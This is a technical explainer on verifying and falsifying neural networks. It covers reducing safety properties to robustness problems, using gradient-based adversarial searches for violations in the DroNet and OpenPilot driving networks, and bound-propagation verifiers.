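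### The prefix network

DroNet's pixel values already lie between 0 and 1, but other networks have inputs with other ranges. The ACAS Xu rule described earlier applies to distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet. The prefix rescales such inputs so that every reduced problem has the same input region, in which each number runs from 0 to 1. If lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper bounds on input i, the prefix computes

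xᵢ = (uᵢ − lᵢ) zᵢ + lᵢ

where zᵢ is the new input. For the ACAS Xu distance this is 300z + 1500, which gives 1,500 feet at z = 0, 1,650 at z = 0.5 and 1,800 at z = 1. For DroNet, every range has width 1 and starts at 0, so the prefix simply copies the image.

Shriver and colleagues define the prefix as a fully connected layer, in which every output has a weight for every input. For DroNet, the weight matrix would have 1.6 billion entries, all but 40,000 of them zero. It would be more efficient to scale each pixel separately or leave the prefix out.

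Because the prefix enforces the limits on individual inputs, the suffix doesn't have to check them. Otherwise the DroNet suffix would need 80,000 more hidden neurons, two for each pixel.

Some rules compare an input with an output. Suppose a network receives a drone's current speed and outputs a target speed, which must never exceed the current speed by more than 1 metre per second. The suffix needs both numbers to check this, so the reduction carries the inputs past the original network and places them beside its outputs, which is why the list u contains both. Bak and colleagues mention relations of this kind as a strength of DNNF, the tool in which Shriver and colleagues implemented the reduction.

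The complete network applies the prefix to z to get x, computes N(x), and passes N(x) and x together to the suffix.

### Why a rule about all images can look local

The region that contains every z is called the unit cube, and for DroNet it has 40,000 dimensions. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel. Under this distance, the cube is also a ball of radius 0.5 centred on a uniform grey image whose pixels all equal 0.5, because pixel values range from 0 to 1.

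The DroNet rule covers all images, but it has the form of a local robustness property when the grey image is the chosen image and 0.5 is the permitted distance. Adversarial attacks are designed to search this kind of region, so they can be used to look for violations of the rule.

The problem has the form of a local robustness problem, but the perturbations it allows are large. Each pixel can change by up to 0.5, which is enough to take any pixel all the way to black or white. This limit is about 16 times the one that Bouzidi and colleagues set for their attacks on driving planners.

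The grey image itself needs a separate check, which takes one run of the network. Some tools search for images whose class differs from that of the starting image. If the grey image already violated the rule, such a tool would search for images that obey it.

### The equivalence theorem

Shriver and colleagues prove that the original property holds for the original network if and only if every robustness property that the reduction produces holds for its new network. They call the two forms equivalid. The proof combines three lemmas, one for each part of the construction.

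1. The outputs and inputs of the original network satisfy a disjunct exactly when Au ≤ b. This only requires rearranging the inequalities, apart from a complication with strict ones.
2. The suffix outputs a sum of 0 exactly when Au ≤ b, for the reasons given above.
3. The prefix can produce every input that the disjunct permits. To produce a particular xᵢ, set zᵢ = (xᵢ − lᵢ)/(uᵢ − lᵢ), which lies between 0 and 1 whenever xᵢ is within its bounds.

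If an image x violates the original property, it satisfies at least one disjunct, and by lemma 3 some z in the unit cube produces x. Lemmas 1 and 2 imply that the new network for that disjunct outputs a sum of 0 at z, so z is a counterexample to the robustness property.

Conversely, suppose some z gives a sum of 0. By lemmas 1 and 2, the image x that the prefix makes from z satisfies the inequalities in the suffix, and the prefix keeps x within the limits on individual inputs. So x violates the original property. This half of the proof also shows that passing z through the prefix recovers a usable counterexample.

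The published proof of lemma 3 has a small gap. It divides by uᵢ − lᵢ, which is zero if the property fixes an input at a single value. The lemma still holds in that case, because every zᵢ then produces the right value.

The theorem does not guarantee that the resulting robustness problem is easy to verify. The new network still contains all of DroNet, so the reduction does not help a verifier that cannot finish on DroNet itself.

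### Strict inequalities

The DroNet rule permits a turn of exactly 5 degrees, so a violation on the left requires an angle strictly below −5. The suffix can only test for "less than or equal to", so Shriver and colleagues replace −5 with the next lower number the computer can represent, about −5.00000048 in the common 32-bit format. Their worked example and the table above keep −5 for simplicity and would wrongly flag a turn of exactly 5 degrees.

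This replacement relies on computers representing only a limited set of numbers, as Shriver and colleagues acknowledge. The real numbers have no next number below −5, so a verifier that treats the network as an exact mathematical function could prove the rewritten rule even though some image has an exact output of −5.0000002. That violation is less than a millionth of a degree, which is too small to matter for steering. The rounding errors that Szász and colleagues exploited are a greater threat because they can change the network's output.

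Comparisons between two scores are more error-prone. "Pullover minus sneaker is less than 0" becomes "pullover minus sneaker is at most −1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵", the negative 32-bit number closest to zero. Some processors round numbers this small to zero to save time, and on those processors the suffix would flag two equal scores as a violation.

### Ties between the two outputs

A more serious problem can arise from how a tool handles ties between classes. At a violation, the sum and the constant are both 0. The sum is never negative, so class 1 can tie with class 0 but never score higher. Exact ties are rare in an ordinary classifier, but here every image that violates the rule produces one.

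Shriver and colleagues require the sum to be strictly greater than the constant, so a tie counts as a violation. But classification software usually picks the class with argmax, a function that returns the position of the highest score. When two scores are equal, common versions return the earlier position, which here is class 0, "no violation". An attack that relied on this convention could find a violation and fail to report it. It would be worse for a verifier to check only whether the sum was at least as large as the constant. That is true of every network, so the verifier would report every property as proved.

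The test therefore has to be stated explicitly. When Shriver and colleagues adapted TensorFuzz, a tool that searches by altering inputs at random, they had it check directly whether the sum was less than or equal to the constant. Another solution is to replace the constant 0 with a small positive number such as 0.001. Class 1 then has the strictly higher score at every real violation, but also at a few near misses, such as p = 0.1005 with an angle of −8°, so each counterexample needs checking on the original network. DNNV already does this whenever a verifier reports a violation.

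### Input regions that are not boxes

The prefix can only produce a box, a region with separate lower and upper bounds for each input. If the permitted inputs form another shape, the prefix covers the smallest box around that shape, and the suffix rules out the points in the box that lie outside it.

In the two-pixel camera example, a property might apply only to images where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. These images form a triangle that fills half of the unit square. The prefix still covers the whole square, and the suffix gets an extra neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This neuron outputs 0.7 for the image (0.9, 0.8), so the sum it feeds into cannot be 0, whatever the network does. The theorem still holds, but half of the region being searched is irrelevant to the property.

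With more inputs, the irrelevant part can take up almost the whole box. For example, suppose the requirement limits the L1 distance from a chosen image, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixels. The images within that limit fill half of the smallest box that contains them when there are two pixels, but only one part in 3.6 million when there are ten.

The suffix can also become impossibly large. Shriver and colleagues count 50 properties with L1 limits among those their algorithm supports, for a self-driving car network called DAVE that has 30,000 inputs. Writing an L1 limit as linear inequalities takes one inequality for each combination of plus and minus signs, so two inputs need 4 and 30,000 inputs need 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰. No computer could store a suffix with one neuron for each inequality. An extra layer that first computed the absolute changes would solve the problem with about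 60,000 neurons, but the published algorithm has no such layer. The finding that the algorithm could express everything in 16 of 17 sets of test problems is therefore partly theoretical.

The DNNF tool accepts only boxes and unions of boxes, which Shriver and colleagues describe as a choice of convenience. It cannot handle, for example, a set of six properties of an image classifier. Each property concerns the images on part of a straight line between an ordinary picture and an adversarial example. The box around that part of the line also contains images that take some pixels from one picture and some from the other, which the property was not meant to cover.

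A prefix that produces only the images on the line segment would fit this case much better. If a and c are the images at the two ends, x = a + t(c − a) produces exactly the images between them as t goes from 0 to 1. The new network then has a single input, t, instead of one for every pixel, and the suffix has no input conditions to check. The equivalence proof works for any prefix that can produce all the permitted inputs and no others. A generative model can similarly serve as a prefix to limit the check to realistic images.

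### Reducing to reachability instead

Some verifiers accept reachability properties but not robustness properties. Shriver and colleagues cite Reluplex as an example, while MIPVerify requires local robustness properties. DNNV can convert a property into either form.

The reachability version differs mainly in the final requirement, which is that the sum must be greater than 0 for every permitted input. For the left-hand DroNet problem this is

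h₁ + h₂ > 0 for every image

A verifier then only has to find a lower bound for one number, and the constant output is no longer needed. Ties between classes no longer matter either, although the verifier must still distinguish "greater than 0" from "at least 0".

This version has no prefix, leaves the precondition unchanged, and gives the suffix only the original network's outputs. It therefore cannot express the rule that compares a drone's target speed with its current speed, because that inequality involves both an input and an output.

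Leaving out the prefix helps with image networks. Neurify, another verifier, requires convolutional layers to come before fully connected ones, and a fully connected prefix would break that order. MIPVerify, however, sometimes needs a prefix because it accepts only input regions with sides of equal length. A prefix could turn other boxes into cubes, but at the time DNNV could not add one to a convolutional network, so MIPVerify could not run on some of the test problems.

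Shriver and colleagues measured how much DNNV helped by pairing 13 verifiers with 19 sets of test problems. Of the 223 pairs that could in principle work, 68 worked without DNNV and 166 with it. DNNV also converts file formats and simplifies networks, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from property reduction. Some verifiers now accept more complicated properties directly, but according to Afzal, most of them still work best when the condition on the outputs is simple.

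Researchers still use DNNF. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which concerns physical systems run by software, builds a neural network from data, then uses DNNF to turn a reachability property of that network into local robustness problems.

### Properties of two networks

The reduction can also compare networks. Suppose engineers compress DroNet to fit on a smaller drone and want the compressed version to steer within 5 degrees of the original on every image. They can join the two networks into one that sends the same image through both and returns both outputs. The property is violated if the steering angles differ by more than 5 degrees in either direction, which again gives two disjuncts.

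This time each disjunct contains a single inequality, so each suffix needs only one hidden neuron. For images where the original's angle is the larger one, the neuron computes

ReLU(5 − (angle of original − angle of compressed version))

If the original outputs 12 degrees and the compressed version outputs 4, the result is ReLU(−3) = 0, which is a violation. If the compressed version outputs 10 degrees instead, the result is 3 and there is no violation.

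Shriver and colleagues describe joining the networks by concatenating their inputs and their outputs. Taken literally, this would give a network built from two copies of DroNet 80,000 inputs in total, and it would need 40,000 equations to make the two images identical. Feeding one image to both networks avoids the equations and keeps the input region a box.

Verifiers had trouble with joined networks. Shriver and colleagues built a set of 291 properties that compare two image classifiers, one with 62,464 neurons and the other with more than 588,000. They could not run any of their five verifiers on these properties. Four did not support several networks or several paths through one network. The fifth, ReluDiff, was designed to compare networks but accepted only fully connected layers.

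A related kind of property compares a network's outputs on two images. For DroNet, such a property might require the collision probabilities of two images to be within 0.2 of each other if no pixel differs by more than 0.01. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, check these properties by self-composition, joining a network to a copy of itself. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) also studies them, and points out that local robustness cannot describe a relation between several runs of a network. Both works call such a requirement global robustness, although it is much weaker than requiring every input to get the same class.

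For DroNet, this property links each pixel in one image to the matching pixel in the other, so the permitted pairs of images do not form a box. The reduction algorithm could handle them with 80,000 extra neurons in the suffix, two for each pair of pixels, but DNNF could not. A prefix that made the second image by adding a change of at most 0.01 to each pixel of the first would need far fewer extra neurons. The suffix would then only need to reject second images with pixel values below 0 or above 1, and those checks would be unnecessary if the prefix clipped the values.

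## Searching for violations with adversarial attacks

After the reduction, a falsifier tries to lower a single number. In the left-hand DroNet problem, that number is S(z) = h₁ + h₂ for an image z, and the falsifier searches for an image that lowers it to 0.

Adversarial attacks usually follow the gradient of S, because random guessing rarely works with 40,000 pixels. The gradient lists, for each pixel, the rate at which S would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Software can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the layers, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. Brightening each pixel in turn and measuring the effect would take 40,000 runs.

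### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, starts from some image and repeats one update:

zₜ₊₁ = clip(zₜ − α sign(∇S(zₜ)))

Here ∇S is the gradient, α is the step size, and sign replaces each entry of the gradient with 1, −1 or 0. A pixel gets darker or brighter by α, whichever would lower S. The clip is the projection, which moves any pixel outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. That range is 0 to 1 for the DroNet rule and a narrow band around the pixel's original value for a local property.

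The two-pixel camera from earlier makes a small example. Its turn score is the difference in brightness between the pixels, and the requirement that the score never exceed 0.9 is false. The suffix needs only one hidden neuron, so S = ReLU(0.9 − turn score). Starting from (0.70, 0.45) with α = 0.1, PGD reaches a counterexample in four steps:

| Step | Image | Turn score | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.70, 0.45) | 0.25 | 0.65 |
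| 1 | (0.80, 0.35) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | (0.90, 0.25) | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | (1.00, 0.15) | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 4 | (1.00, 0.05) | 0.95 | 0 |

Without the clip, the fourth step would have raised the first pixel to 1.1.

The same attack fails when it starts from the uniform grey image (0.5, 0.5). Both hidden neurons of the camera network then have an input of exactly 0, where common software takes the slope of a ReLU to be 0, so the gradient is 0 and the image never changes. PGD uses random restarts to avoid this problem. It starts from a random point in the permitted region, and if it finds no violation within a fixed number of steps, it starts again from another random point. In the toy case, almost any random start works, because two random brightness values are almost never equal.

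The step size has to suit the size of the region being searched. Bouzidi and colleagues attacked driving planners with 20 steps of 2/255, searching within 8/255 of each original pixel value, which is enough to cross that range several times. Moving a pixel from mid-grey to black at that step size would take 64 steps. Step sizes that work well for small perturbations can therefore be far too small for a rule about all images.

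### How the suffix affects the search

The equivalence theorem guarantees that S is 0 exactly where the image breaks the rule. It gives no guarantee about the shape of S elsewhere, and a gradient search depends on that shape.

The ReLUs in the suffix can make the search harder. When an image already meets one of the conditions for a violation, the corresponding neuron's output and slope are both 0, so that condition has no influence on the next step. Suppose an image gives p = 0.05 and an angle of 2 degrees. Only the steering neuron is active, and S is 7. The next step might bring the angle to −6 degrees but raise p to 0.3, which lowers S to 0.2. Now only the risk neuron is active. A further step might lower p to 0.08 while the angle rises to −4 degrees, which raises S to 1. The search can go back and forth for some time before it meets both conditions at once.

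The units also matter, because if S adds an angle in degrees to a probability, the angle dominates. A step that moves the angle 1 degree in the right direction but raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 still lowers S by 0.5, even though it makes the image a much worse candidate on risk.

Large values of S can also stop the search. Attacks on classifiers commonly maximise the cross-entropy loss instead of minimising S directly. With class scores of S and 0, that loss is log(1 + e^(−S)), so raising it lowers S. Its slope has size 1/(1 + e^S), which shrinks quickly as S grows. Software often computes the slope by subtracting the probability of class 0 from 1, and in single precision that probability rounds to exactly 1 once S exceeds about 16.6. In the left-hand problem, a right turn of 12 degrees gives S = 17. The computed gradient is then 0 for every pixel, as it was for the grey image in the toy case.

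The sigmoid that produces p causes a similar problem. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.001 at p = 0.999. When p is close to 1, changing the pixels hardly changes p, so the risk neuron contributes almost nothing to the gradient even though its condition is far from met.

The DroNet rule in the files that Shriver and colleagues distribute avoids most of this. It limits the sigmoid's input a instead of p, and gives the steering limit as 0.0873 radians instead of 5 degrees. Now a outweighs steering in S, because lowering a by 1 reduces S as much as turning another 57 degrees to the left. In their example run, PGD found a violation in 0.69 seconds, or 2.33 seconds including the reduction.

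An engineer can change this balance by multiplying an inequality by a positive constant. This doesn't change which images satisfy the inequality, so the equivalence theorem still applies. *UniAda* (Zhang, Keung and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights automatically while attacking a driving network's steering and speed outputs together. At each step, it gives more weight to whichever output it has made less progress on. In tests on three networks, it caused larger errors than fixed equal weights in most comparisons. It was designed to push both outputs away from their original values, but the same idea would suit a suffix with several neurons.

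Another option is to replace the sum with a score built from minimums and maximums, which is negative when the system breaks its specification. Researchers who search for faults in physical systems run by software usually minimise a score of this kind. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses this form. For the left-hand DroNet problem, the score would be the larger of p − 0.1 and angle + 5. Only the larger of the two affects the gradient, so the choice of units matters even more than with a sum. However, the score can keep falling after the image first breaks the rule, which leads the search towards a clearer violation. S is 0 wherever the rule is broken, so an attack that stops as soon as it reaches 0 may return an image that only just breaks the rule. The new score cannot fall below −0.1, because p cannot go below 0, but constraining the sigmoid's input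 a instead of p removes this limit.

### The 2021 study

Shriver and colleagues tested how well the reduction works with six existing falsifiers. These were the random-search tool TensorFuzz and five adversarial attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single large step in the direction of the signed gradient.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps from a fixed starting point.
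- PGD does the same from random starting points.
- DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as if it were linear and moves to where the class would then change.
- LBFGS uses a general-purpose optimisation algorithm to look for a small change that produces a chosen output.

The study compared five adversarial attacks with four verifiers: Reluplex, Planet, ERAN and Neurify. Every tool had up to an hour per problem, with eight processor cores and 64 GB of memory. The attacks ran with their default settings. PGD could restart until the hour was up, but the other four ran only once because repeating them would have given the same result.

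| Networks | Problems | Falsifiers found | Verifiers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroNet | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Two DAVE driving networks | 100 | 82 | 33 |
| Two classifiers of handwritten digits | 20 | 20 | 17 |

PGD and BIM each found violations of all ten DroNet rules, while many of the other falsifiers struggled. BIM used only one fixed starting point per problem, so violations of these rules can't be hard to find. The violating images look like noise, which limits what we can learn from them about real flights.

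The four verifiers scored 0 on DroNet because they couldn't run on it. None of them supported its residual blocks, which add a layer's input to its output. So the comparison doesn't show how well their methods would have worked on DroNet.

The DAVE results are a fairer test of search because one verifier could at least run. The problems are local reachability properties of two networks that steer a car, each with 30,000 input values. The falsifiers found 82 violations, including every one that the verifiers found. BIM found 74, PGD 73 and FGSM 69, so running several attacks revealed at least eight more violations than the best single attack. TensorFuzz found none, although it was the best falsifier on ACAS Xu, whose networks take only five inputs. Shriver and colleagues suspect that its random changes cannot cover a space of 30,000 dimensions well enough.

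Neurify was the only verifier to find violations. It found 33, all on the smaller DAVE network, which has 10,277 neurons, and ran out of time on the other 17 problems for that network. On the larger DAVE network, which has 82,669 neurons, it ran out of memory. The falsifiers' median time to find a violation barely changed, from 20.2 seconds on the smaller network to 20.7 seconds on the larger one. Across all the test problems and falsifiers in the study, the median was 16 seconds.

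These medians count only successful searches. Three of the six falsifiers found violations on the larger network, compared with four on the smaller one. DeepFool went from 44 violations to none, perhaps because its default settings no longer suited the problem.

The choice of verifiers also favoured the falsifiers. ERAN's method focuses on proving properties and found no violations anywhere in the study, while Planet crashed on almost 20% of the problems. On ACAS Xu, where the networks are tiny, Neurify was often faster than the falsifiers, though the falsifiers found three violations that the verifiers missed. The study is good evidence that attacks find violations quickly in large image networks, but weaker evidence about verifiers, and the ones it tested are now old.

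### OpenPilot

DroNet is a small research network. A follow-up study, *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification* (von Stein and Elbaum, 2022), applied the same tool, DNNF, to software that people use on the road. It searched for faults in supercombo, the main driving network of OpenPilot. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai that keeps a car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car in front.

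Supercombo takes two consecutive camera images and three other inputs, including a memory of its earlier state. It outputs 6,472 numbers that describe, among other things, the positions of lane lines, the probable positions of cars ahead and the path to follow. It has 356 operations, compared with 74 in the largest network from the 2021 study.

DNNF couldn't run on such a network without changes. It accepted only one input, so the researchers extended it, for PGD only, to let the attack change the images while the other three inputs stayed fixed. They also added support for an operation that splits data into separate streams, and corrected the handling of convolutional layers, where the tool had assumed simpler settings. The two main extensions took about 80 hours and 300 lines of code, most of it for tests. Von Stein and Elbaum expect this kind of engineering work to be the main obstacle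 for most network designs.

They tested three properties, each limiting how much an output may change when the camera image changes slightly. The attack could alter the image by a distance of up to 10, presumably measured in steps on the 256-level brightness scale. For each property they used ten real images and ran the attack ten times on each. A run could restart up to 100 times, with 100 steps per start.

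| Output and permitted change | Runs with a counterexample | Images with a counterexample | Average total time | Time spent searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the lane lines, 10% | 17% | 4 of 10 | 222.6 s | 142.8 s |
| Position of the nearest lane lines, a quarter of a lane width | 47% | 6 of 10 | 123.6 s | 44.6 s |
| Confidence in the positions of cars ahead, 10% | 58% | 6 of 10 | 197.4 s | 46.5 s |

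The attack found a counterexample to at least one property for nine of the ten images. In one image, the predicted right lane line moved 1.118 metres to the right, exceeding the limit of 0.925 metres. The left line moved only 0.302 metres, so the road appeared to curve gently to the right when it didn't. The altered image looks grainy, but a person can still make out everything in it. Random noise of the same size hardly changed the network's outputs on any of the ten images, so the violations depended on the specific changes the attack made.

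The rest of the time went to reducing the network and simplifying the property. Von Stein and Elbaum say this preparation took by far the most time. It did for the second and third properties, where it took 64% and 76% of the total. For the first, the search itself took 64%, because the attack needed an average of 88 restarts.

Unlike the ten DroNet rules, these are local properties around real images. Their counterexamples still look like roads, so they are more relevant to driving. But each property covers only the surroundings of one image, and the ten images used come from a dataset of more than 522,000. The properties also compare the network's output with its output on the original image instead of with the correct output. If the original output was wrong, a large change could be an improvement.

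### Newer driving models

Attacks on driving models have multiplied since then, but few test a stated safety rule. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful if the planned path moves more than a chosen distance from the original. Such an attack violates a local reachability property, but a path can move a long way without becoming dangerous. *AttackVLA* (2025) is a benchmark for attacks on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its attacks aim to cause either any error or specific actions the attacker chose in advance.

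The attack by Bouzidi and colleagues comes closer to testing a safety property because the benchmark checks the planned path for collisions, road departures and other specific failures. Their attack maximises a combination of forward movement, sideways drift and sudden braking, chosen to make those failures more likely. They compared it with a standard PGD attack designed only to increase the model's training error. On one planner, the standard attack left the collision rate at about 8%, almost the same as with no attack, while theirs raised it to 25.8%. On the other three planners, the collision rate was between 9% and 31% under the standard attack and between 38% and 51% under theirs.

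A second comparison helps explain the difference. Another existing attack used the same PGD loop, number of steps and limit on pixel changes as the safety-based attack, but aimed to increase the planner's training error. Its gradient was, on average, almost unrelated to the direction that would cause a collision, whereas the safety-based attack's gradient pointed partly in that direction. This supports the reduction's approach of making the violation itself the target of the search.

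However, combining several goals in one objective can weaken an attack. When Bouzidi and colleagues removed the braking term from their objective, the collision rate on one planner rose from 49% to 57%, because slowing down conflicts with driving into the car ahead. The reduction runs a separate search for each disjunct partly for logical reasons, but this also keeps incompatible goals, such as turning too far left and too far right, out of the same sum.

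The rule must also describe the danger well. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), PGD increased the average error in predicted paths at crossings by a factor of about 50 to 65. Many of the resulting paths left the lane or broke the rules of the intersection but were still smooth enough to satisfy ordinary limits on movement. A limit on sharp steering, like the one in the DroNet rules, could miss such failures.

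The position paper *Attack logics, not outputs* (2025) argues that attacks should generally aim to break logical rules about what a network should conclude from an image's contents, and shows that ordinary attacks are a special case. Such rules would suit some newer driving models, such as those in *ReasonBreak* (2026), which output written reasoning as well as a path. One could require the path to slow the car whenever the reasoning mentions a pedestrian ahead. Checking this would require converting the text into numbers, a step DroNet doesn't need because its collision probability is already a number.

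Other researchers search for difficult traffic instead of changing pixels. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) used more than 500 recorded driving segments and had nearby vehicles cut in, brake suddenly or merge in front of the car. The driving models UniAD and VAD did markedly worse in this traffic. These failures are easier to interpret than those caused by a noisy image because another driver could cause them.

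A violation in the network's output also needn't lead to an accident. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* that only some adversarial patches on the road or on other cars both make the network's predictions wrong and cause unsafe driving. To test OpenPilot's other safeguards, they skipped the search and put errors of a realistic size directly into the network's outputs.

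### When a search finds nothing

A failed search cannot prove that a property holds, and it is weaker evidence the more often the attack misses violations that exist. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes its gradient-free method as sound but incomplete, meaning that every violation it reports is real but it can miss some. On one ACAS Xu network, the method failed to find a counterexample in 4 of 100 runs, even though it had only five inputs to search.

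Misses are much more common in image networks. The OpenPilot attack found counterexamples to the first property on four images. These images accounted for 40 of the 100 runs, but only 17 of the 40 succeeded. The other 23 failed after 100 restarts each, although a counterexample existed within the permitted distance.

Weaker attacks miss more violations. In the appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, PGD found violations in 85 of 100 runs on properties of a clothing classifier, while FGSM found them in 71 of 100. The property was therefore false in at least 85 runs, so FGSM missed a violation in at least 14 of its 29 failed runs. The appendix lists failed attacks as "unknown" or "timeout", never as evidence that the property holds.

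Using more attack steps can make just as much difference. When Bouzidi and colleagues increased the number of steps in their attack on one planner from 5 to 50, the collision rate rose from 32% to 61%. Testing with only 5 steps would have made the planner look about twice as robust as it was. For the same reason, *ReasonBreak* is slightly misleading in describing its search over many perturbations as estimating an upper bound on attack success. The search is stronger than the single random change made at each step of its driving simulation, but a better search could still find more successful attacks.

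Random restarts allow a limited statistical conclusion. If a fraction q of random starting points leads PGD to a violation, the chance that n independent restarts all fail is (1 − q)ⁿ. If 100 restarts all fail, q is below 3% with 95% confidence. This bounds only how often that attack succeeds from a random start, not the number of images that break the rule or the chance that the drone's camera will capture one.

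Even that conclusion is of little use if the gradient is 0 at most starting points, because the attack then barely searches. An engineer can check for this by recording S at every step. If S falls steadily and then levels off above 0, the attack has explored at least part of the region, and it is worth repeating the search with other attacks. Shriver and colleagues recommend running several in parallel and stopping at the first violation. If S never changes, the cause may be the units or a saturated sigmoid, and the failed search is almost no evidence that the property holds.

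## Proving that no violation exists

An attack looks for one image that brings S, the sum computed by the suffix, down to 0. A verifier calculates a lower bound on S that holds for every image in the region. If this bound is above 0, the rule holds throughout the region. Otherwise, the rule may be false, or the bound may be too loose.

### Bounding the sum

Interval bound propagation is the quickest way to get a lower bound. It starts with the range of each pixel, computes the range of each neuron in the first layer, and continues layer by layer until it reaches S. The resulting ranges contain every possible value but are often much too wide, because the method ignores how neurons depend on one another.

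In the left-hand DroNet problem, S = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂). The value y₁ is positive when the reported risk is too high for the rule to apply, and y₂ is positive when the drone is not turning too far left. Suppose a small controller, with its outputs rescaled for simplicity, produces y₁ between −1 and 1 and y₂ = 0.5 − y₁. This controller turns sharply left only when it reports high risk, so it obeys the rule.

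Intervals cannot show this. They give y₂ a range of −0.5 to 1.5, so either ReLU could be 0, and the lower bound on S is 0. That bound allows for y₁ and y₂ both being negative, which never happens.

Linear relaxation keeps track of the connection. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input y lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

ay ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

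where the slope a can be any number from 0 to 1. With a slope of 1 for both neurons,

S ≥ y₁ + y₂ = y₁ + (0.5 − y₁) = 0.5

This proves the rule. The bound is also exact, since S equals 0.5 when y₁ is 0.25.

The proof depends on choosing good slopes. With slopes a₁ for risk and a₂ for steering, the lower bound is 0.5a₂ − |a₁ − a₂|. Setting both slopes to 0 gives a bound of 0, while setting a₁ to 1 and a₂ to 0 gives −1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as PGD searches for good pixel values.

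Checking outputs together matters in real image networks too. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified networks that locate landmarks in a picture, such as points on a parked aircraft. Earlier methods checked each landmark's error separately. Luo and Liu checked all the errors together, and their method still worked under strict error limits where the separate checks failed. The DroNet rule also relates two outputs. If p ranges from 0.05 to 0.2 over some region and the steering reaches 8 degrees to the left, neither output's range is enough to show safety. The rule can still hold if the sharp turns occur only where p is high.

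### Splitting into cases

The suffix only adds ReLUs together, so with the right slopes the relaxation loses no precision there. But inside the controller, some ReLUs have negative weights in the next layer, and the bounds can become too loose even with the best slopes.

Consider a camera with a single pixel x between 0 and 1, and a network that computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(4x − 3), r = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

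The requirement is that r is always positive. It holds, because r never falls below 0.25.

| Method | Lower bound on r | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.75 | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation with the best slope | −0.25 | Unknown |
| Linear relaxation after splitting at x = 0.5 | 0.25 | Holds |

The relaxation uses the upper bound h₂ ≤ x, because the input to h₂ ranges from −3 to 1. This bound is far above the true value of h₂ for most images. Splitting the range at x = 0.5, where h₁ switches on, fixes this. If x is at most 0.5, both neurons output 0 and r is 0.25. If x is at least 0.5, h₁ equals 2x − 1 and the input to h₂ ranges only from −1 to 1. The upper bound becomes h₂ ≤ 2x − 1, so r is again at least 0.25.

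In branch and bound, the verifier splits the problem into cases, discards every case whose lower bound is above 0, and splits the rest again. It can split on whether a neuron is on or off, or on the range of an input. Splitting inputs works well for a network like ACAS Xu, which has only five. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed as on or off, the network is linear there, so the verifier can calculate the exact minimum and either prove the case or find a counterexample.

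With n undecided neurons, a verifier can face up to 2ⁿ cases, so good verifiers try to discard cases early. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the developers' descriptions of two such tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN bounds many cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU) and uses the conditions from each split to tighten the bounds in that case. NeuralSAT uses a technique from programs that solve logic puzzles. When it finds that a combination of on and off neurons is impossible, it records the conflict and never explores that combination again.

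### How hard the problem is

In 2017, Katz and colleagues, who developed the verifier Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of linear conditions. A "yes" answer is quick to check by running the network on that input, but finding the answer is as hard as solving any other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. One such problem is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C".

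A ReLU can represent a 3-SAT clause such as "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(C − A − B) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it is satisfied. All the clauses are satisfied when their neurons' outputs sum to 0, just as the DroNet suffix gives 0 when an image meets every condition for a violation. The network also needs neurons that reject inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known method can do.

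The NP-completeness result concerns the hardest networks, so it does not show that DroNet is one of them. Ladner and colleagues describe 100 test networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Trying every combination of values for 100 variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, yet four of the tools solved all 100 problems correctly. NP-completeness means that a verifier can take far longer on one network than on another of the same size, and nobody can promise in advance that it will finish.

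A counterexample is much easier to check than a "holds" answer, which in general has no short certificate, only a record of all the cases the verifier ruled out. Ladner and colleagues list requiring such records as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Why the verifiers of 2021 failed on DroNet

The verifiers in the study by Shriver and colleagues could not run on DroNet's residual blocks, so they failed before its size mattered. Many early verifiers assumed a single chain of layers and could not represent the path in such a block that skips some of them. This was mostly a software limitation, and the bound-propagation methods in α,β-CROWN now routinely handle residual connections.

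Proving the property over 40,000 free pixels would have been harder. If a local property lets each pixel change by 1/255 in either direction, each pixel has a range of 2/255. In a rule about all images, the range is 1, or about 127 times as wide, and so are the ranges of the sums that feed the first layer's ReLUs. Most of those ReLUs could then be either on or off. For example, a neuron that subtracts the brightness on one side of an edge from the brightness on the other can receive almost any value when both sides are free. The ranges widen further in the next layer. Splitting the inputs is impractical, since halving every pixel's range once creates 2⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ cases.

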